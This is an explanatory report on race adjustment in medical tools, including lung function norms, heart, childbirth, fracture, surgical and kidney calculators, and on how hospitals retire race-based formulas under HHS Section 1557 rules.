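He falls below 80% if exposure explains more than about 46% of the gap. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which estimates for FEV1 ranged from 2% to 43%, but these are probably too low. They rely mostly on adult income and education, which are weak indicators of the air a person breathed as a child or whether the person was born early. A 1996 study of South African bank workers used a broader measure of social status, including household fuel and home ownership, and found that it explained as much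 of the variation in lung function as race did. The evidence therefore neither supports the 62% figure nor shows that it is wrong.

### Why predicting death cannot settle it

Researchers used to check a norm on healthy volunteers whose data had not been used to build it. GLI-Global has to fail this test within each racial group, because it uses the same expected values for every group and the volunteers' averages differ between groups. A race-specific norm can pass the test and still be wrong, because volunteers with no diagnosis may have lungs that never grew fully.

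Several studies therefore tested which norm better predicts illness or death. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (Non, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) found that race-specific norms did not improve predictions of breathlessness or of lung changes visible on CT scans. Other studies found that Black and white people with the same percent of predicted lung function had more similar death rates when researchers used one norm for both. These findings were a major reason for the societies' decision.

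Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this kind of evidence with a deliberately bad norm that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. They compared it with the two real norms in Americans who had smoked or who had a lung condition or symptoms. The table gives the AUROC of each norm's z-scores.

| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same norm for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
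| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Phlegm for over three months | 0.591 | 0.592 | 0.583 |

The norm without an age adjustment was far better at predicting death and about as good at predicting symptoms. This is probably because FEV1 falls with age, so a low score on that norm mostly identifies old people, who are more likely to die soon. Doctors could not use such a norm, because it would label most healthy 80-year-olds as ill.

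Black Americans die younger on average, mostly for reasons other than lung disease, so any norm that gives them lower scores will predict death a little better, even if their lungs are healthy. Bhakta and colleagues accept that the better match with survival "may be coincidental and not causal".

Evidence of lung damage is more convincing. One study cited by Bhakta and colleagues compared rates of emphysema, the destruction of the lungs' air sacs, in Black and white people in the same range of FEV1. The rates were more similar when the researchers used an averaged norm instead of race-specific ones. Causes of death outside the lungs can't explain that result, which suggests that race-specific norms were hiding some disease.

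Following the people whose results change would be a more direct test. Epocrates summarises a study in which 19.2% of Black patients went from normal to abnormal under GLI-Global. Their FEV1 then declined about as fast as that of Black patients whose results were abnormal under both norms. That supports the new classification, but the summary does not include the rate of decline for Black patients who were normal under both. If their FEV1 fell equally fast, the result would not show which norm is better. GLI-Global also moved 15.0% of white patients in the study from abnormal to normal, and some of them may have disease that doctors will now miss.

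### One result, several decisions

The same percentage can help a person in one setting and harm them in another. Bhakta and colleagues worked through hypothetical patients with results near real cut-offs, using the GLI-2012 "Other" norm as the average.

| Decision and cut-off | Black norm | Averaged norm | White norm | Effect of moving from the Black to the averaged norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral for a lung transplant, FVC below 40% | 42% | 38% | 35% | Patient gets a referral |
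| Breathing support for muscle weakness, FVC below 50% | 57% | 53% | 49% | No change |
| Exercise test before lung cancer surgery, predicted FEV1 after surgery below 30% | 31% | 28% | 26% | Patient needs another test first |
| Life insurance, cheaper rate at FEV1 of 60% or more | 60% | 56% | 52% | Patient pays more |

Suppose the man who blew out 3.00 L is Black and has an FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.73. If he sees a doctor about a cough, a result of 78% under the averaged norm is more likely to lead to further tests than 85% under the Black norm. The lower percentage also helps him if he claims compensation for dust damage. But if he applies to become a firefighter, it disqualifies him, because the standard that Diao and colleagues used rules out anyone with an FEV1 below 80% and a ratio below 0.75.

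No single norm can suit all these uses, because they require different kinds of fairness. A doctor needs a given score to mean the same risk for everyone, and an averaged norm comes closer to this. An employer who wants Black and white applicants to pass at the same rate needs scores to be distributed the same way in both groups, and only race-specific norms achieve this. The impossibility theorem shows that no score can do both when the groups' risks differ.

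### Proposals for each use

For diagnosis, Bhakta and colleagues tell doctors to treat results near the lower limit of normal as uncertain and to consider symptoms, history and scans. They also discuss testing everyone between the ages of 20 and 25, so that doctors could later compare patients with their own earlier results instead of a norm. This would remove much of the dispute, but it would be expensive and wouldn't help today's older patients. Laboratories could also print several norms side by side, which would show the uncertainty but leave busy doctors to choose among them. In *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, Hughes (2024) prefers to note the patient's ethnic origin on the report without changing the numbers.

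Another option, FEV1Q, replaces the predicted value with the volume that only 1% of patients of the same sex with abnormal lungs fall below, and divides FEV1 by it. In several studies it predicted death and COPD flare-ups better than percent of predicted FEV1. Because it doesn't adjust for age, some of its advantage in predicting death may come from age, as with the bad norm. It also can't show whether a result is unusual for a given person, and it doesn't work for children.

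**Jobs.** According to OSHA's *Spirometry Testing in Occupational Health Programs*, breathing tests can play a central role in job assignments. WorkCare's *OSHA Updates Cotton Dust Standard* reports that the cotton dust rule now requires race-specific norms from a 1990s national survey. Nobody knows whether people with lower average volumes face more danger at work. Bhakta and colleagues suggest measuring workers' lung function before exposure begins and letting those near a cut-off take the job with closer monitoring and better protection. Employers could also test the ability the job requires. The 1974 study found that Black and white men needed the same ventilation to reach a given level of exercise, which suggests that an exercise test would not need a race adjustment.

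Some participants in the 2021 workshop favoured keeping race-specific norms for hiring. Others objected that using different norms for different purposes would be complicated and open to bias. Their objection is reasonable, because an employer or insurer could choose whichever norm saved it money.

Surgeons remove part of a lung to cure early cancer, and they use FEV1 to estimate whether the patient can manage with the rest. In a study by Bonner and colleagues, surgeons were less likely to recommend the operation for Black patients when they saw results based on a race-neutral norm. Some patients could therefore miss a cure, while others could avoid serious complications. Guidelines already include an exercise test for patients who fall below the cut-off, so the main safeguard is making sure they get it before anyone rules out surgery.

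**Disability.** Race adjustment has often saved employers money. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes how the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning argued in the 1990s that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit because their lungs were normal by race-specific standards. The judge rejected the argument in 1999. By contrast, the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, uses the same lung-function table for all races.

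In July 2024 the panel responsible for the American Medical Association's impairment guide, which most states use for workers' compensation, agreed to adopt GLI-Global in the guide's next update. A year later, some programmes at the Department of Veterans Affairs and OSHA still required race-specific norms, so the disability payments that Diao and colleagues projected depend on a rule change.

FEV1 is a poor guide to whether someone can work, a larger weakness that changing the norm won't fix. In early studies, FEV1-based estimates of exercise capacity differed from measured capacity by as much as 150%. Khazanchi and colleagues want ratings to rely more on symptoms, need for oxygen and ability to do the job. They also want agencies to encourage workers whom the old norms disadvantaged to seek a new rating, much as transplant programmes gave Black patients back their waiting time. Khazanchi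 and colleagues suggest accepting both kinds of norm for a limited period because some white workers would lose money under the new norm.

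## Removing or keeping race in heart, childbirth, fracture and surgery calculators

Unlike reference values for lung function, risk calculators predict events that researchers can count, such as heart attacks, broken hips and deaths in surgery. Including race improves the predictions of some calculators but not others, and its effect on patients also varies.

### From four heart equations to two

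The Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013 estimate the chance of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. The developers fitted four of them, for Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and doctors used the white versions for everyone else. Each has the same form:

risk = 1 − S^exp(patient's score − group's average score)

S is the share of the group expected to go ten years without an event if their risk factors are average. The score is a weighted sum of age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes.

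The equations used different sets of weights for Black and white patients instead of adding a fixed number of points for race. For a 55-year-old man with unremarkable readings, they give a risk of about 5.3% if he is white and 6.1% if he is Black. But cholesterol has a much larger weight in the white men's equation. With the published weights, a 50-year-old male smoker with a total cholesterol of 280, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 35 and normal blood pressure has a risk of about 15% if he is white and 10% if he is Black. The race-specific equations raised the estimate for many Black patients and lowered it for some.

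The equations are also outdated, because their data came from people who joined studies between 1968 and 1990, and heart disease has since become less common. In *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the equations overestimate today's risk by 40% to 80%.

The American Heart Association introduced the replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. Its developers used records from more than three million Americans. They kept separate equations for women and men, dropped race, and added kidney function and statin use. Doctors can also enter a measure of long-term blood sugar, urine protein, and a deprivation index for the patient's zip code. PREVENT covers ages 30 to 79, estimates risk over 10 or 30 years, and predicts heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes. According to the American Geriatrics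 Society's *E-LeNS Email Archive* (2025), it also accounts for the chance that a patient dies of something else first, which lowers the estimates, mostly for older people.

### Is PREVENT more accurate for everyone?

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which leave out race, predicted deaths better than the older equations in nationally representative data, in both ranking and calibration (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*). A doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* says that "once race was removed from the equation, the science got more accurate". But the developers also changed the data, the other inputs and the statistical method, so the comparison can't show that removing race helped. Removing it could have reduced accuracy,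 with the other changes more than making up the difference.

Calibration by group is a better way to look for such a loss. The calibration slope measures how much observed risk rises for each one-point rise in predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too high, and above 1 they are too low. The first two rows of the table come from the PREVENT developers' own validation. The other two come from *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025), which followed 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California.

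| Equations and outcome | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, heart attack and stroke | 0.56 | 0.52 | – | – |
| PREVENT, heart attack and stroke | 1.26 | 1.06 | – | – |
| PREVENT in California, heart attack and stroke | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| PREVENT in California, the same plus heart failure | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.84 |

The old equations predicted almost twice the true risk in both groups. PREVENT is much closer, but it underestimates the risk of heart attack and stroke more for Black patients than for white patients. Using the California slopes as a rough guide, a predicted risk of 5% means a true risk of about 6% for a Black patient and 5.4% for a white patient. The difference disappears in the version that also counts heart failure. This matters because doctors use the heart attack and stroke version for decisions about cholesterol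 and the version with heart failure for blood pressure. In California, PREVENT ranked patients by risk equally well in both groups, with a concordance of 0.76 for heart attack and stroke in each.

A single "Asian" term that corrected the average error would have made predictions worse for Indian patients, whose slope was 1.01, compared with 0.71 for Filipino patients and 0.77 for Chinese patients. These results come only from people with a regular doctor, and the researchers excluded 339,715 others because at least one input was missing. Only 631 Black patients in the study had a heart attack or stroke.

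Developers hoped that the deprivation index would provide some of the information that race used to provide. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, using data on 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt in Tennessee. The index lowered the estimates of patients who were not Black but did not change those of Black patients, whose risk PREVENT tends to underestimate, so it only partly narrowed the gap.

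A person's own circumstances might be more informative than a zip code. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026) followed 1,998 adults in Baltimore, 56% of them Black and 39% poor or nearly so. PREVENT ranked their risk of dying from heart disease better than the old equations did, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.71. Among people with the same PREVENT estimate, those without a job died of heart disease at 3.4 times the rate of the others (95% interval 1.8 to 6.4), but adding employment to the model improved its ranking only slightly. The study had only 55 deaths from heart disease. Many of the people without jobs were out of work because they were ill, so unemployment may partly have been a sign of poor health.

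### Who qualifies for statins and blood pressure drugs

Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), used survey data on 7,765 adults to calculate what would happen if doctors switched to PREVENT and kept the old treatment thresholds. Those thresholds are a ten-year risk of 7.5% for statins and 10% for some blood pressure treatment. The average estimated risk would fall from 9.0% to 4.6%. Because more people would fall below the thresholds, 14.3 million fewer Americans would be taking or advised to take a statin, and 2.6 million fewer would be taking or advised to take blood pressure drugs.

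| | Statins, old equations | Statins, PREVENT | Change for blood pressure drugs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black adults | 49.1% | 39.2% | −2.0 |
| White adults | 44.9% | 36.9% | −1.4 |
| Hispanic adults | 35.9% | 30.7% | −1.3 |
| Asian adults | 36.6% | 30.0% | −1.4 |
| Women | 37.1% | 32.5% | −0.8 |
| Men | 50.7% | 39.8% | −2.0 |

Slightly more Black adults than white adults lost eligibility for treatment, though more of them still qualified. The difference between men and women was much larger. Diao and colleagues estimated that the lost treatment would lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years and 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, which statins can cause. The extra heart attacks and strokes would affect similar shares of Black and white adults (0.062% and 0.065%).

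Those projections assumed unchanged treatment thresholds, but the guideline writers lowered the thresholds when they adopted PREVENT. For people with a blood pressure of 130–139 over 80–89 and no other reason for treatment, the 2025 American blood pressure guideline replaced the 10% risk threshold with 7.5%, and it counts heart failure in the risk. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of adults eligible for drugs barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.6%. About 523,000 people gained eligibility, 88% of them women, and about 101,000 lost it, 87% of them men and 41% of them Black. Twice as many Black adults gained eligibility as lost it (82,000 and 41,000), but the estimate of losses is based on only a few survey participants.

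The March 2026 cholesterol guideline went much further. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026), drugs that lower LDL cholesterol are now reasonable at a ten-year risk of 3% to 5% and recommended at 5% to 10%. The guideline also lets doctors treat some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is high. Spitz and colleagues estimate that the share of adults eligible for a statin rose from 39.8% to 54.3%, or 11.2 million more people. When they left out the 30-year rule, the number of newly eligible people fell by about two-thirds.

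Percentages published by Spitz and colleagues imply that eligibility rose from about 47% to 58% among Black adults, despite the worry that fewer of them would qualify, and from about 39% to 55% among white adults. The study found no significant link between race and new eligibility. Black adults gained less mainly because more of them already qualified. They made up 10% of the population but 16% of the people who lost eligibility. Only 80 survey participants lost it, so the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

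Lowering the threshold can't restore the old ranking of patients. In the Vanderbilt data, the old equations gave Black patients an average risk of 8.5% and white patients 7.5%. PREVENT gives 3.8% and 3.6%. Wright and colleagues found that with a 3% threshold, eligibility among patients not yet on statins would rise by 32.7% for white patients and fall by 4.7% for Black patients. Their calculation predates the guideline and leaves out the 30-year rule, so it overstates the loss under current practice. But it shows that the new equations brought the two groups closer together, whatever the threshold.

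Whether that convergence is a mistake depends on true risk, which can be estimated from the calibration slopes. With the California slopes, a true risk of 5% corresponds to a PREVENT estimate of about 4.1% for a Black patient and about 4.6% for a white patient. Black patients between those two estimates have a true risk at which the guideline recommends a statin, but their estimates fall in the range where a statin is only considered reasonable. A doctor can still prescribe one. The loss is small, in line with the small benefit that Coots and colleagues estimated for including race in statin decisions. It is also much smaller than the existing gap in care. Wright and colleagues note that Black patients who qualify for statins are less likely than white patients to take them.

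Race can also enter at a later step. After calculating the risk, a doctor may order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries and compare the result with other people's. According to the American Heart Association's summary of the guideline, the percentiles for that comparison are still based on age, sex and race.

### Birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another or try for a vaginal birth. Most attempts succeed. An attempt that fails ends in an unplanned caesarean, which is riskier than a planned one, while repeated caesareans make later pregnancies more dangerous. In 2007 a network of American hospitals published a calculator that estimates the chance of success as e^w ÷ (1 + e^w), where

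w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × body mass index − 0.671 (if Black) − 0.680 (if Hispanic) + 0.888 (if any earlier vaginal birth) + 1.003 (if a vaginal birth since the caesarean) − 0.632 (if the reason for the caesarean is likely to recur)

For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 30, no earlier vaginal birth and a previous caesarean for a reason that is unlikely to recur, the predicted chance of a vaginal birth is 69% if she is white and 53% if she is Black or Hispanic. The deduction for being Black or Hispanic is about as large as the one for a recurring problem in labour.

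Those two figures fall on either side of 60%. *Automating Racism* describes research in which women who attempted a vaginal birth with a score below 60% had twice the rate of complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. That finding helped the calculator spread and gave doctors a reason to advise surgery below 60%. The race term could thus change a woman's classification from a good candidate for labour to a poor one.

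In 2021 the developers published a version that removed race and ethnicity and added whether the woman takes medicine for long-standing high blood pressure. Its AUROC was about 0.75, the same as the original's. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists supported the change. All three women in the example now get the same estimate.

The unchanged AUROC doesn't show whether that estimate is right for each of them. If Black and Hispanic women really succeed less often, for reasons the other inputs don't capture, the new version must overestimate their chances on average and underestimate white women's. A calibration plot for each group would show this. But the outcome is also open to doubt, because a doctor decides when to stop a labour. If doctors stop Black women's labours sooner, the 2007 calculator's predictions reflect that habit. Versions adapted abroad left race out, and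 *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* treats this as evidence that race was unimportant. It is weak evidence about American hospitals, where the racial categories have different social meanings and the care associated with them differs.

The balance of risks matters as much as the chance of success. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latina women had more life-threatening complications with a planned caesarean than with a vaginal birth, while the two were similar for white women. This suggests that the old calculator steered Black and Latina women towards the riskier option, but the comparison makes labour look safer than it is because it leaves out attempts that ended in a caesarean. Black women who had an unplanned caesarean had the highest estimated rate of complications of any group. Doctors also tend to plan caesareans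 for women who are already ill, which makes planned surgery look riskier. A fair test would compare all women who tried for a vaginal birth, whatever the result, with similar women who did not.

It is even harder to tell whether the new calculator has changed how many women have caesareans. The American rate of vaginal birth after a caesarean rose from 10.7% in 2010 to 16.2% in 2020, according to *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (Chehab, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024). That rise came before the 2021 calculator, so a further increase since then would be little evidence that the calculator had an effect, unless the rate rose faster among Black and Hispanic women than among white women.

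### Fracture risk

FRAX, a calculator used worldwide, estimates the ten-year chance of a broken hip or another major fracture from age, sex, weight, smoking, earlier fractures and, if available, a bone density scan. The American version also adjusts for race. Vyas and colleagues reported that it multiplies a white woman's estimate by 0.43 for a Black woman with the same answers, 0.50 for an Asian woman and 0.53 for a Hispanic woman. American guidelines advise drugs when the risk of a hip fracture reaches 3%. A white woman with a risk of 5% qualifies. The corresponding estimates are 2.2% for a Black woman, 2.5% for an Asian woman and 2.7% for a Hispanic woman, so none of them qualifies.

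Two expert bodies examined the adjustment and disagreed. In 2024, a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research advised that fracture calculators stop adjusting for race and use one model that reflects the whole American population. Its main reason was thin evidence. The studies that tested the American version enrolled only women, most of them white, and recorded few fractures in Black and Hispanic women. In those two groups, the score ranked risk little better than chance.

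Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that a working group of the International Osteoporosis Foundation refused to drop the race adjustment. The group replied that a single model would itself be unfair to Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, and recommended keeping the adjustment with newer data. Suppose white women make up three-quarters of the population and the other women have half their risk. A race-free model would multiply every white woman's estimate by 0.875. If treatment starts at an estimated risk of 3%, white women with a true risk between 3.0% and 3.4% would lose treatment they need, and other women would qualify at a true risk of 1.7%. Those other women would take a drug with costs and side effects for roughly half the intended benefit.

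The foundation has the better argument about average risk. People with a broken hip nearly always go to hospital, so the records are good. If Black and white women had equal risk, the records would have to miss 57% of Black women's hip fractures to produce a factor of 0.43. But the task force is right that an average this coarse can be badly wrong for one patient. The calculator also ranks risk poorly within a group, so it can't identify the Black women who will break a hip, whatever multiplier it applies to all of them. A bone density scan partly solves this problem, but a low score can lead doctors not to order one.

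### Surgical risk

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons has kept race in its models for heart operations. In the bypass example from Vyas and colleagues, entering "Black" instead of "white" raised the predicted risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%, about one extra death per 1,000 operations. Few patients would change their decision because of that difference. The same increase in odds matters more for patients at higher risk, because it would raise an estimate of 7.0% to 8.2%, past the 8% that heart specialists have used to define high risk when choosing between open surgery and a valve inserted through a blood vessel.

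The surgeons argue that removing race would make the model less accurate mostly for patients who are already worse served, and would understate their risk from an operation. It would also affect comparisons between hospitals, which divide the deaths that occurred by the deaths expected under the model. If a hospital does 1,000 low-risk bypasses on Black patients and six die, the ratio is 1.02 with the race term (5.9 expected deaths) and 1.22 at the white rate (4.9 expected deaths). Without the race term, hospitals that serve Black communities would look worse for the same work, and some surgeons might respond by turning patients away.

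Critics interpret the same ratio differently. If worse care causes the additional deaths, adjusting for race excuses that care by counting the deaths as expected. The surgeons have said that they don't know the mechanism, and without it nobody can tell which interpretation is right. Researchers could make progress by comparing Black and white patients within the same hospital. If the difference shrinks, the race term mostly reflects where Black patients have their operations, and it overstates the risk for a Black patient at a good hospital. The hospital's own results would then be a better input than race for counselling a patient. The society could grade hospitals by publishing results separately for Black and white patients, which would show any difference without penalising a hospital for the patients it accepts.

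### Donated kidneys and infant infections

The Kidney Donor Risk Index predicts how soon a transplanted kidney will fail. Until the American transplant network removed race from the index in 2024, it multiplied the predicted risk for a kidney from a Black donor by about 1.2. Surgeons are more likely to decline kidneys with a high index, so the multiplier could waste usable organs. Much of the added risk probably comes from variants of one gene, APOL1, and only about one in eight Black Americans carries two copies of the risky forms. The multiplier therefore raised the predicted risk for every Black donor's kidneys because of a minority of them. Testing donors for the gene would be more accurate than either version of the index.

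The calculator for urinary infections in small children, developed in Pittsburgh, put the risk roughly 2.5 times higher for children who were not Black. If a child who was not Black had a calculated risk of 4%, a Black child with the same symptoms would have a calculated risk of 1.6%. Doctors usually test the urine when the risk reaches 2%, so the Black child might go home untested with an infection that can scar the kidneys. The developers replaced race with two facts a parent can supply: whether the child has had a urinary infection before and how long the fever has lasted.

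| Tool | Former role of race | Current state | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease risk | Separate equations for Black and white patients | PREVENT, without race, in the 2025 blood pressure and 2026 cholesterol guidelines | More accurate overall, but underestimates heart attack and stroke more for Black patients (slope 1.21, against 1.08 for white patients); statin eligibility up from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults (Spitz and colleagues) |
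| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lowered the chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, from 69% to 53% in the example | Race-free since 2021 | AUROC about 0.75 before and after; effect on caesarean rates not established |
| FRAX, American version | Multiplied risk by 0.43 to 0.53 for Black, Asian and Hispanic women | Race kept; expert bodies disagree | Fewer of these women qualify for drugs; removal would shift treatment away from white women |
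| Heart surgery risk | Raised the risk of death for Black patients, from 0.492% to 0.586% in one example | Race kept | About one extra predicted death per 1,000 low-risk operations |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | Multiplied the risk of failure by about 1.2 for kidneys from Black donors | Race-free since 2024 | Kidneys from Black donors get a better score; effect on their use not established |
| Urinary infection in small children | Lowered the risk for Black children | Race replaced by earlier infection and length of fever | No loss of accuracy in any group, according to Khor and colleagues |

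## Taking a race-based tool out of use, and what the law requires

After a medical society publishes a race-free formula, the old one keeps running in laboratory systems, devices and phone apps until somebody replaces it. A hospital has to find every copy, choose a replacement, identify and tell the patients whose results will change, switch off the old version and check that it stays off. Each of these steps can fail, and American law now covers some of them.

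### Finding every copy

In January 2025 the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sent hospitals a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. It suggests keeping a register of tools, asking vendors which inputs each tool uses, and testing whether the output changes with the patient's recorded race, sex or age. The register has to cover much more than AI, because a kidney formula can be in the hospital's laboratory system, an outside laboratory's system, a pharmacist's dosing table, a bedside calculator and an order set (a ready-made bundle of tests and treatments that a doctor orders together).

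Changing the race entry doesn't reveal every use of a race-based equation. A dosing program or an early warning model may have no race field but take its eGFR from a laboratory that still applies the race coefficient. American laboratories used to print two kidney results on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and a referral template may still use one of them.

Staff can check which kidney function formula their software uses by entering a test patient. For a 50-year-old man recorded as Black with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, the 2021 formula gives an eGFR of 20 after rounding. A result of 21 or 22 means the software still uses the race coefficient. A result of 18 or 19 means somebody deleted the coefficient from an older formula without refitting it.

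Language models can bring a withdrawn formula back after the hospital has removed it everywhere else, because they learn from decades of articles and textbooks that include it. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each. All four repeated some race-based medicine, and two gave claims about Black people's muscle mass as justification for the race term in the kidney formula. Those models are obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, and a hospital has to test the model it uses. Staff should ask each question several times, with and without the patient's race, because the answers can vary. It is safer to have the language model pass the patient's numbers to a fixed calculator than to let it recall a formula.

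### Choosing a replacement and counting the changes

A hospital can adopt a race-free version of a tool if the developers have published one. If they have kept race, as in the American version of FRAX and the surgeons' calculator, a hospital that objects can stop using the tool. It can also enter the same race for every patient, but nobody has validated the resulting formula.

Before switching, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the past year's patients and list everyone whom the change would move across a threshold. The list needs to include people who would lose eligibility, such as white patients who qualified for transplant waiting time under the 2009 kidney formula but don't under the 2021 one. The hospital has to decide in advance whether these patients keep the referrals they already have.

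Measuring filtration directly would settle a close case, but it takes at least four hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). That is too long to do for everyone on the list, but reasonable for the few patients whose treatment depends on the result. A cystatin C test is a quicker way to check a patient's estimated filtration.

### Telling patients

The Inquirer describes how a patient named Anderson learned that her transplant centre, at Jefferson in Philadelphia, had corrected her waiting time. She received a notice that she should have joined the list in December 2017, and a few days later a staff member phoned to explain that this was good news. "I had more questions than anything," she told the newspaper, including how this could have happened.

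One patient's reaction can't show how most people feel, but a phone call before the letter would have let her ask her questions at once. The caller also needs to be able to explain how it happened, which means admitting that the hospital used a formula that made her kidneys look healthier because of her race.

Hospitals also need to contact patients whose care becomes less intensive. Someone who loses a kidney disease diagnosis may still be taking a reduced dose of a drug, or may have told an insurer about the diagnosis. These patients are easy to overlook because campaigns against race-based tools have focused on the people the old formula harmed.

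### Switching off the old version

Older spirometers may not offer GLI-Global, the race-averaged lung norm that replaces the race-specific ones, because a spirometer's norms are part of its software. Until the manufacturer updates the machine, staff can select the "Other" norm from the 2012 set, but its normal range is narrower than GLI-Global's, so it will classify more people as abnormal. Clinics that test cotton workers have to keep race-specific norms for those tests.

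Hospitals also switch at different times. Jefferson's transplant centre adopted a race-neutral calculation of kidney function (eGFR) in 2021, according to its *Nicoletti Kidney Transplant Center Takes Swift Action to Address Equity in Transplantation*, but the national transplant network did not require one until the summer of 2022. A Black patient who moved between hospitals in those years could get a different eGFR at each, even if his kidney function had not changed.

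The same thing happens within one hospital when it switches formulas. A Black patient's eGFR falls by about 8%, which can look like worsening disease, while a white patient's rises by about 6%, which can hide a real decline. The laboratory can prevent both mistakes by recalculating earlier results with the new formula and printing the formula's name beside every value. It should also keep the original results, because some patients could not find the old laboratory records they needed to claim transplant waiting time.

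After the switch, the HHS letter recommends training staff, letting them override and report suspect results, auditing tools in routine use and reviewing past decisions. The hospital should rerun its test patients through the tool after every software update, since an update can restore an old setting. It should also follow each patient on its list of changed results, because the overall referral rate can stay flat, as it did at Stanford, even if the change greatly affected a few people.

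### Philadelphia and New York

In 2023 the Philadelphia insurer Independence Blue Cross convened the Regional Coalition to Eliminate Race-Based Medicine with 12 health systems and hospitals. According to Temple Health's *Philadelphia-Area Coalition Announces the End of Race Adjustments*, all member health systems have stopped adjusting for race in kidney function estimates, spirometry, the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean and the guidelines for anaemia in pregnancy. The coalition also campaigned to remove race from the Kidney Donor Risk Index, and it has ten more tools on its list, including FRAX, the surgeons' calculator and two breast cancer calculators.

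Temple Health reports that the new kidney calculation helped more than 721 patients move onto or up the transplant list, and that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023. These figures don't measure what the coalition added, because the transplant network had already banned race-based kidney formulas and ordered every American programme to correct its Black candidates' waiting times. Philadelphia's programmes would have had to make many of these changes anyway. Some of the 63 would probably have received a kidney even without the correction. The coalition may have made more difference to lung tests, childbirth and anaemia, where no national body could compel a hospital to change, but Temple Health gives no patient numbers for those.

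New York's coalition, CERCA, chose three priorities: kidney function, lung function and vaginal birth after a caesarean. The city's health department asked each member to drop race from at least one of these calculations, and to plan how to measure the effect and reach patients harmed by the old version. The plans for evaluation and patient contact go beyond what Philadelphia announced.

### Section 1557 and decision tools

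Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. That covers nearly every hospital. In May 2024 the department applied the prohibition explicitly to decision tools in a regulation, HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). The relevant part, 45 CFR 92.210, has three paragraphs:

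- **(a)** A hospital must not discriminate on any of those grounds through its use of "patient care decision support tools". This has applied since 5 July 2024.
- **(b)** It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This has applied since 1 May 2025.
- **(c)** For each tool identified under (b), it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from using it. This has also applied since 1 May 2025.

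The definition of a tool covers paper flowcharts and simple equations as well as AI, if they support clinical decisions. It excludes software for tasks such as billing or scheduling when those tasks are unrelated to patient care.

The regulation does not ban race as an input. HHS declined to require any particular remedy and said it would judge each case on its facts. To decide whether a hospital tried hard enough to identify its tools that use race, officials may consider its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with a health equity officer would have to do more than a small clinic.

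A hospital's duty is independent of the developer's, so it can't defend itself by blaming the developer. It does not have to obtain training data, but if it has reason to believe that a tool uses race, it should check public sources or ask the developer. HHS also wrote that hospitals can learn of a risk from medical journals, professional associations and news reports. HHS had already listed categories of suspect tools, including those for heart surgery, fracture risk, lung function and birth after a caesarean, so a hospital that uses one of these would struggle to argue that it didn't know of the risk.

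The department's standard is clearest for the kidney formula. The letter tells hospitals that still use the race coefficient to ensure that patients entered as "Black" don't get fewer referrals or transplant listings than they would if entered as "non-Black". Switching to the race-free formula meets this standard automatically.

FRAX is a harder case because the race entry can decide whether a Black woman qualifies for treatment, but defenders of the adjustment argue that her risk really is lower. HHS has not said whether accuracy justifies a race term, although it describes race as "highly suspect" and age as more likely to have a clinical purpose. A cautious hospital could calculate her score twice, once with her race entered as Black and once as white, and offer a bone density scan when the two scores fall on different sides of the treatment threshold.

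Paragraph (b) also covers sex, so a hospital should list tools such as the separate troponin thresholds for women and men. HHS did not say how suspicious it would be of sex as an input. Those thresholds should be fairly easy to justify, because there is evidence that the upper limit of normal troponin differs between healthy women and men.

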